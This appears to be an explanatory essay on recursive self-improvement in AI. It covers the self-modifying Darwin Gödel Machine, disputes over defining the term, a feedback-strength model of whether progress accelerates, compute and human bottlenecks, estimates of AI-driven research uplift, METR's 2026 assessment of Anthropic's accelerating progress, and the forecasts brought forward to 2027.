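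The claim is plausible given what else AI could do by then, but it is hard to check. OpenAI published this definition in the same post that declared success, and the definition sets no required success rate or limit on help. The intervention figures in the post are for tasks of four to eight hours, well short of a few days. A human intern also needs help, so frequent interventions don't contradict the claim, but they mean a system can meet the goal and still be far from able to run a project.

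The 2028 goal would be a much bigger change. Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, which is the first step of the loop and the one where AI had made the least progress. OpenAI says this researcher would work under human supervision. OpenAI could therefore meet its goal without achieving full recursive self-improvement, in which people do none of the steps.

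### A program that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies itself more than any of the systems above, though self-modification is separate from autonomy in research. This small coding agent, mentioned earlier, raised its score on the SWE-bench programming test from 20% to 50% by editing its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so the Darwin version tests its changes instead. It also keeps an archive of earlier agents to branch from, so a version with a mediocre score can still lead to a good one later.

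Within this narrow setting, the machine carries out most of the self-improvement loop alone, from finding its own weaknesses to adding working versions to the archive. People chose the test, wrote the rules for selecting agents and supplied the underlying language model. The agent can give that model better tools for viewing and editing files, but it can't make the model itself more capable.

The experiment does provide some evidence that an improver can get better at improving, because the full system outperformed a version in which the agent making the changes stayed fixed. This comparison is close to the swap test described earlier. It is possible here because the tested task, editing code, is also the skill the agent needs to modify itself. Building a frontier model's successor requires new data, large training runs and decisions about what the model should be good at, so skill at editing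 code would help with only part of the job.

### Arguments about the word

People who agree on all these facts still disagree about whether to call them recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists the terms writers have used since Good's 1965 paper, most of which never caught on outside the publication where they first appeared. Mowshowitz's November 2026 round-up of reactions to the METR report includes a post by Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, on what to call the different degrees of RSI.

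The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses one of the loosest definitions of RSI, "when AI systems help train their successors". RSI had clearly begun by this definition, but not by Anthropic's, which requires full autonomy. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the LessWrong writer invertedpassion (2026) argues that a crude form is already under way, because AI agents now help with every part of producing the practice tasks on which companies train new models. Anthropic could accept all of that and keep its own definition. These disagreements are about the meaning of the term, since the people involved would give much the same answers if asked, step by step, what AI does and what people do.

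Salvaggio's objection is also partly about wording. He asks what the "self" is in recursive self-improvement. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is the agent's code. At Anthropic or OpenAI, an organisation of people, models and computers improves, and each new model is a different system from the ones that helped to build it. Whether to call that organisation a "self" is a matter of taste, and the answer would not change anyone's forecast of how fast it will improve.

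But Salvaggio also objects on empirical grounds, citing a technical paper's argument that any such loop relies on some signal to stand in for human judgement. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a test score, so it cannot detect anything important that the score misses. Salvaggio further argues that agents with the same training lack the variety that a self-sustaining loop needs, and he expects them to converge on the same tasks and ideas if left to themselves.

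Anthropic, like Clark, thinks AI research is mostly routine engineering and seldom needs the kind of judgement Claude lacks. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, each person who has it could direct far more work than before. Better definitions won't settle this disagreement, but repeating the NeurIPS study with newer models would help, especially if the agents had to decide for themselves when to give up on an idea.

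## When self-improvement sustains itself

AI could do every step of AI research and still not cause an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Each advance in AI increases the amount of research AI can do, but it also uses up one of the easier improvements, so the next is harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the extra research more than makes up for the extra difficulty.

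In most industries, progress doesn't sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that steady progress has taken ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. AI is unusual because the product can itself do research. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips.

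### The condition for acceleration

Feedback strength, r, is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles once. Quality here means efficiency, so software that is twice as good does the same work with half the computing power. If r is 2, doubling total effort doubles quality twice. If r is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple before quality doubles once.

Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of software quality takes 1/r doublings of total research effort, which multiplies the total by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the software is also twice as efficient after each doubling, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and a given amount of work takes half as long. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long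 as the one before.

If r is 1, this factor is 1 and progress is exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17 months | 57 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
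| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days |

Improvements get harder to find in every row. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more effort than the last, but progress still accelerates because the AI workforce has grown by 100%. Whether an explosion happens depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, so evidence that they are getting harder is not enough to rule one out.

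The formula makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that no step waits for a person, and that chips are needed only to run AI researchers, not to test their ideas. It assumes that r stays the same as software improves, although r would have to fall if software approached a limit. It also assumes that a thousand copies working for a day achieve as much as one copy working for a thousand days. If the copies duplicate each other's work, the threshold is still 1, because estimates of r from past progress already reflect duplication, but the pace changes more gradually. For example, if twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast, the second doubling with r = 2 takes 10.1 months instead of 8.5.

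The model also leaves out gains in intelligence, because better software only increases the number of AI researchers. Ord points out that this makes it a model of a "labour explosion" and something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from a period when people did most of the work. If software efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, r is the number of times efficiency doubles in a year divided by the number of times effort doubles. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that both triple every year, so r equals 1, which is the threshold. Their efficiency figure comes from a 2024 study of language models. For effort, they use estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold.

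Small changes to these inputs move r across the threshold. Other cited studies estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year for the initial training of the largest models, and by up to 10 a year for the whole process of building a model. If effort triples each year, these figures give an r of about 0.8 and 2.1, which covers nearly the whole range of the table. An estimate of 3.5 times a year gives an r of 1.1.

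Effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort now grows fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, r is only about 0.7. They keep their lower estimate of effort growth because they don't know how much companies spend on each input.

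Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also examined the historical record, in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. According to Cunningham and his colleagues, it implies that progress in AI software would slow if a fixed number of people did the research. This could be true whether r is above or below 1, because r doesn't determine whether progress accelerates until AI supplies the labour.

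In 2026 AI still did only part of the research, so Cunningham and his colleagues also ask how much more research gets done when models improve. They measure improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the next doubling takes twice as much effort, so a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort to keep the pace steady, which is about 15% more effort per point.

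To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude in 2026. If AI made little difference in February 2025, research effort grew by about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about 50%, and if one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 16.

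Cunningham and his colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, because engineers may overestimate their own uplift and labour is only part of what research needs. But the figure is an average over a period in which AI's contribution grew from little to a great deal, and they expect the gain per point to keep rising. The same model could therefore fall short of the threshold over the past two years and exceed it soon afterwards.

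### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that it would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger. He accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and he expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

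His estimate draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model. In that model, if the loop is five to ten times too weak, each ECI point adds only 1.5 to 3% to research effort instead of the required 15%. At that rate, AI would have multiplied research effort by about 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points between the two Claude models, not by 4. Naam and Cunningham's team therefore disagree mainly about how much useful research AI adds.

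Naam's low figure fits the data he cites from OpenAI. His October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), notes that token use per researcher at the company rose 124-fold, while each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so token use measures how much AI the researchers used. The number of experiments is a closer measure of useful output, but it misses any improvement in how people choose experiments. A shortage of chips could also keep the number low however good the AI was.

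The weakest part of the calculation is this step from better AI to more research, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence". In October, Naam called the result a "tentative calibration" and said it should change as new data came in. He also argued that running huge numbers of agents in parallel would not keep the loop going, because parallel agents solve many problems faster but help much less with harder ones. If he is right, a million copies working at once would achieve far less than the simple formula assumes.

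Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Salvaggio reports METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, and this counts against Naam's claim. But a loop can speed up progress even if it can't sustain itself. Suppose each gain leads, through better AI, to a further gain half as large. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. So a loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself could double the pace of progress for as long as companies kept adding people and chips as before. At the strength Naam estimates, the loop would increase the pace by only 11 to 25%. If AI caused most of the doubling, his estimate is probably too low, but he could still be right that the loop can't sustain itself.

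*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) also cites work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress took more resources than the last, and they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. We would expect both findings if the research budget were growing and the loop were below the threshold. But they don't rule out a loop just above it, because effort per doubling also rises there.

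### Ord on vertical asymptotes

If r stayed above 1 forever, the simple formula would give infinitely many doublings in a finite time. With r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, they would all fit into about 41 months. A graph of software quality would climb towards a vertical line (an asymptote) at that date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual claim is that such a curve might fit well for a while before something stops the growth.

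In an August 2026 paper, Ord shows that even this kind of growth is harder to achieve than the usual models suggest. Those models treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, since someone has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If a round always takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, however large, so capability at the end of the year is still finite.

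An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shorten towards zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Rounds lasting half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one year. Rounds lasting a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. A fixed gain per round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough, and without that even enormous gains won't produce an asymptote.

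Growth can still be much faster than exponential without an asymptote. Suppose each round adds the square of the current capability and all rounds take equally long. Capability starting at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, but capability remains finite at every date. In the usual continuous models, growth faster than exponential nearly always leads to an asymptote. Ord considers growth without an asymptote the default once the length of a round matters.

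This also limits how far the table above can be extended. With r = 2, the 21st doubling would take less than nine hours. AI would have to complete the whole loop in that time, or gain several doublings from each round. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but improving the initial training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes.

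He thinks progress could plausibly start out exponential at the pace of human research, then become faster than exponential as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, it would settle into a new, much quicker exponential, and finally level off. The faster-than-exponential phase would count as an intelligence explosion, although it has no asymptote. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

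Ord's result makes asymptotes almost useless as a marker. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but it need not be heading for an asymptote. That depends on all the later rounds, so measurements over a limited period can't show whether there is one. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

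### Scarce computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to the final training runs for its products and the rest went to experiments. If better software doubles the number of AI systems doing research but the number of chips stays the same, each system has half as many chips for experiments.

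How much a shortage of chips would slow self-improvement depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If more thought lets researchers choose better tests or learn more from each one, the shortage would slow progress only a little. If every idea needs its own large test, extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of a standard economic model and got different results.

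The size of the experiments may matter more than their number. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements to training help large models much more than small ones. If this is true in general, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could invent excellent algorithms they couldn't use, and capability would level off until more chips arrived. Cunningham and his colleagues suggest another explanation. Companies may have found algorithms suited to ever larger computers because those were the computers they were building. Researchers who knew they would get no more chips might look for different ideas.

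Better software also eases the shortage of computing power directly, since by definition it needs less to train a model of a given quality. This helps most with experiments that researchers can run on small models, and least with testing how an idea behaves at the largest scale.

Another reply is that revenue from AI can pay for more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would pay for more chips and draw trillions of dollars into making them. This could produce a takeoff even with r below 1, but through a different loop, which depends on factories, power stations and investors. Cunningham and his colleagues expect this loop to be slower. It also depends on public consent, and they note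 that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Data could be scarce in the same way. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

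### Steps that stay slow

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, limits how much a process can speed up when part of it does not. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole process becomes ten times faster. Making the AI better at that 90% would not speed the process up any further, because that part already takes no time.

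A step that can't be shortened eventually stops a feedback loop from accelerating. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes nine months of research followed by a three-month training run that nobody can shorten. If the research time shrinks as it would with r = 2, successive doublings take 12, 9.4, 7.5 and 6.2 months. No doubling can take less than three months, so progress approaches exponential growth with a three-month doubling time. Ord describes this minimum on generation time.

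The slow part may also be a piece of software that AI can't improve. Cunningham and his colleagues consider a system with two parts, only one of which benefits from AI research. Progress accelerates at first, then stalls when the other part becomes the bottleneck. They call this a "growth spurt". A growth spurt can also happen when an improvement has a natural limit. For example, if the low-level code that runs a chip uses it at 50% efficiency, better code can at most double its performance. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) presents a similar overall picture, with a year or more of rapid progress from AI-assisted research but no fast takeoff.

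People may turn out to be the slowest part of self-improvement. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to take over any work people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. On this view, even an AI that could do every defined task in a company's research would not cause a sudden change in pace. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster.

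The main reply is that the slow share can shrink. When one step holds up the rest, a company has every reason to direct its AI at it. Eth and Davidson, for instance, considered AI that shortens its own training runs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the human share to disappear as well. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says he thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He adds that today's systems already work about ten times as fast as people.

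This reply is stronger against Narayanan's kind of slow step than against a training run or a chip factory, because better judgement could remove the need for a person, but a factory still has to make the chip. The limit set by the law can also be high. If only 1% of the work stays slow, the limit is a hundredfold speed-up, and a takeoff could be over long before reaching it.

Two people who co-wrote the economics paper said in a July note for METR (2026) that the evidence for these brakes was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. People who have studied the brakes closely still disagree, though less than one might expect. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, and that Daniel Kokotajlo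 put the chance above 50%.

### Faster gains from fixed inputs

Shrinking gaps between successive gains of the same size, with the number of people and chips held constant, are therefore a better marker of an explosion than the share of research that AI does.

Nobody can observe this directly, because companies keep adding both. If outsiders learned that three successive doublings of software quality took 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months, those figures would fit r = 1.2 with a fixed number of chips. They would also fit r = 0.8 if the number of chips running AI researchers grew by about a third from each doubling to the next, a small increase compared with recent growth in the world's supply. If the company then stopped buying chips, progress would keep accelerating if r were 1.2 but slow down if r were 0.8.

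To tell these cases apart, analysts need to know how fast the inputs grew. Cunningham and his colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. They also suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, to see how far one can replace the other. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

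A company could also run a swap test on the loop itself by giving similar teams the same chips and either an older or a newer model. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so on their calibration the team with the newer model would need to be about 15% more productive for self-improvement to sustain itself. A difference that small would be hard to detect, so models further apart would make a better test.

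The result would also depend on what the teams produced. Cunningham and his colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy, and the narrow ones could accelerate alone. A test that measured only software efficiency could therefore show a self-sustaining loop even if AI was getting better at most other work no faster than before.

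## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI can make researchers far more productive without making AI itself improve much faster. Suppose a researcher spends one day setting up an experiment and studying the result, and the model takes four days to train. If AI lets the researcher work ten times as fast, the experiment takes 4.1 days instead of five. The labour uplift is 10, but the research moves only about 1.2 times as fast.

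An intelligence explosion depends on the second number, the acceleration of progress, but most figures that companies publish are for the first. Much of the argument over the 2026 data is about how to estimate the second from the first.

### From labour uplift to faster progress

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, uses a strict definition of uplift. An uplift of 4 means that AI benefits Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI. The speed-up has to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. It is worth more than having four times as many staff, because they would have to coordinate and would sometimes duplicate each other's work.

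Kwa (2026) quotes Greenblatt's rough formula for what uplift does to the speed of research:

speed-up of research = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (increase in research computing)^0.45

With the same amount of computing, an uplift of about 3.5 doubles the speed of research, and an uplift of 4 makes it about 2.1 times as fast.

Even then, AI capabilities would improve less than twice as fast. Research produces better algorithms, but models also improve because companies train them with more computing power each year, and AI assistance does little to speed that up. If each source had contributed half of past progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

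In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that algorithmic progress would have to speed up by a factor of two to three. She assumes that labour and research computing matter equally, so the labour uplift has to be the square of that factor, or 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so staff need increasing help from AI to hold the new pace. She guesses that after several months at double speed, the uplift would have to be about 10.

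### Anthropic's productivity figures

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024. According to Kwa, it reached 2.5 times that level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic says the 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of labour would exaggerate the gain.

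A staff survey in March was meant to avoid this problem. It asked 130 people from Anthropic's research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much.

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. AI tools had improved a great deal by 2026, and Anthropic's staff had far more practice with them, so the trial doesn't show that the survey was wrong by as much. But Anthropic itself expected the true figure to be somewhat below 4, and Greenblatt thought an uplift of 4, on his strict definition, was very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and level of detail of an earlier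 Anthropic survey.

Anthropic's tests of its models don't depend on anyone's memory or self-assessment. In the training-code test mentioned earlier, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times, which shows a large improvement between models on the same task. The absolute number means little because it depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The task also has a fixed goal and a score, and AI was already strongest at that kind of work.

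Choosing what to do next is closer to the research work that people still did. In the next-step test described earlier, which used moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, the best model's suggestion won 64% of the time. Anthropic then ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Together, the two results suggest that the model's suggestions would be better than researchers' choices more often than worse only if researchers made bad choices more than two-thirds of the time. If they made bad choices half the time, the model would have the better suggestion in about 42% of cases. This is a rough calculation, because Anthropic picked clear examples of good and bad choices and most real decisions fall somewhere between. Still, it fits Anthropic's view that people kept an advantage in research judgement.

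### Kwa's estimate from lines of code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out uplift from the amount of code alone. He starts with a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, in this case coding and everything else a researcher does:

uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce 8 times as much code, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This formula assumes that AI helps only with coding.

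It also assumes a particular answer to how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking or running experiments. Kwa tried other answers and found that they made surprisingly little difference:

| Can extra code make up for a lack of other work? | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Partly (the formula above) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
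| Almost entirely | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The reason is that researchers change how they spend their time. If code is of little use without other work, researchers who can code faster will spend most of their day on the other work, so they could produce 8 times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. If code can replace other work, they will code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. These two effects almost cancel out when code output has risen about eightfold, but they would cancel less closely for a much larger or smaller increase.

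The answer depends much more on the formula's two inputs. Kwa chose 50% for coding because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 if the true share were 30%, and 4.3 if it were 70%.

The eightfold increase is just as uncertain, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa tried a middle value of 1.83, which reduces the increase to 4.4. He also allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and got an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it should be, and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the uplift is only about 1.6.

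Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. This is well below the survey's 4, although AI also helps with work other than coding. It fits better with Anthropic's April statement that AI's effect was "well short of" a lasting doubling of the company's overall pace. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes research 1.7 times as fast if computing power stays the same. If better algorithms account for half of all progress, capabilities would improve only about 1.3 times as fast.

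### A trial with a fixed task

A randomised trial is normally the best way to measure uplift, but by 2026 developers were so keen to use AI that METR could no longer run one with a no-AI control group. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of another method, in which every participant used AI but was randomly assigned a model.

Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, extra code or work of little value could not inflate the speed-up.

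This is a small version of the swap test suggested earlier. It shows that a newer model can make people considerably faster at a piece of AI research. It doesn't show how much faster they are than people with no AI, and nobody had to decide what was worth researching. A company could repeat the test with whole projects, but it would then need a way to compare the value of the results.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

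METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 took the more direct approach of looking at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

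They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

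The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which could make the comparison misleading. Anthropic's benchmarks were also becoming saturated, which made differences between the best models harder to measure.

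METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI still could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR therefore found a large acceleration, but one well short of full recursive self-improvement.

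The 80% figure is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of METR's strongest evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

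METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Claude for the work. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company, and had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. METR also raised a more lasting worry, that evaluators who criticise a company's redactions could lose future access.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that this result surprised METR's staff, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Their surprise makes it harder to argue that METR found what it was looking for, though people can still misread evidence that surprises them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

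### Forecasts move to 2027

Five days later, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings implied AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and attributing 80% of that to AI gives about 0.7, or a factor of 1.7. If the causes multiply instead of adding, AI's factor is 1.9^0.8, which also rounds to 1.7.

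This was about five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive in the group.

His August forecast for coding uplift helps explain the low probability, because it implied an uplift of only about 2.5 by November. If coding is half of a researcher's work and AI helps with nothing else, the overall labour uplift would be about 1.6. Under Greenblatt's formula, research would then be only 1.3 times as fast, and total progress would speed up by even less. Either AI was already helping much more than he thought, or the same amount of help was having a larger effect. Lifland and his co-authors examined several possible errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

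They then used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), their milestone for AI that can do a company's research alone. Research taste, in the first row, is judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
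| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, assuming AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gave a later date if the group also assumed that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, because this implied that AI's contribution was growing more slowly than in a typical run.

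All the forecasters now expected SAR to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

The methods give fairly similar results, but they are not independent. Most rely on data from Anthropic, and several results would shift together if METR had overestimated the acceleration or AI's part in it. The first four methods also extend a trend without modelling how automation would change it. They could therefore underestimate future progress if AI keeps speeding up research, or overestimate it if the trend reflects a one-off improvement.

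### Other explanations for the doubling

On the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that something like this has happened before. In 2024 OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on Epoch's index, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025, but not in 2024, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training later.

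This explanation has the advantage of requiring each company to speed up only once. If coding agents double the pace of research, OpenAI might have been expected to speed up a second time, since it also uses them heavily. The public data may not be enough to tell whether it did, because companies delay releasing their strongest models. METR also accepts that AI was not the main reason for Anthropic's fast improvement at first. Its claim about the 80% concerns why Anthropic was still improving so fast a year later, and its reasons for that claim are redacted.

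If Anthropic was catching up, its progress should settle at the new pace, as OpenAI's did, whereas the pace should keep rising if AI's help compounds. But a steady pace would not rule out a contribution from AI, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can also produce a lasting but limited speed-up.

METR's graph has too few points to show its shape clearly. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), replotted them and thought they fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay suspects each pair shares the same initial training. If so, the graph contains even less independent evidence than it appears to.

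*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of the jump, which was that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but said it could not publish the details. Its account makes it more likely that people's own discoveries explain part of the year's acceleration. Mowshowitz replies that a single jump could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones that came after. dprkay agrees that the data show more than a jump, so the two differ mainly over how much faster progress has been since the jump.

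Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress has sped up but attributes less of the speed-up to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments. If AI doubles what researchers can do, Anthropic has good reason to double the chips available to them. In Greenblatt's formula, labour would then account for 55% of the speed-up and chips for 45%, which would lower AI's share from 80% to 44%.

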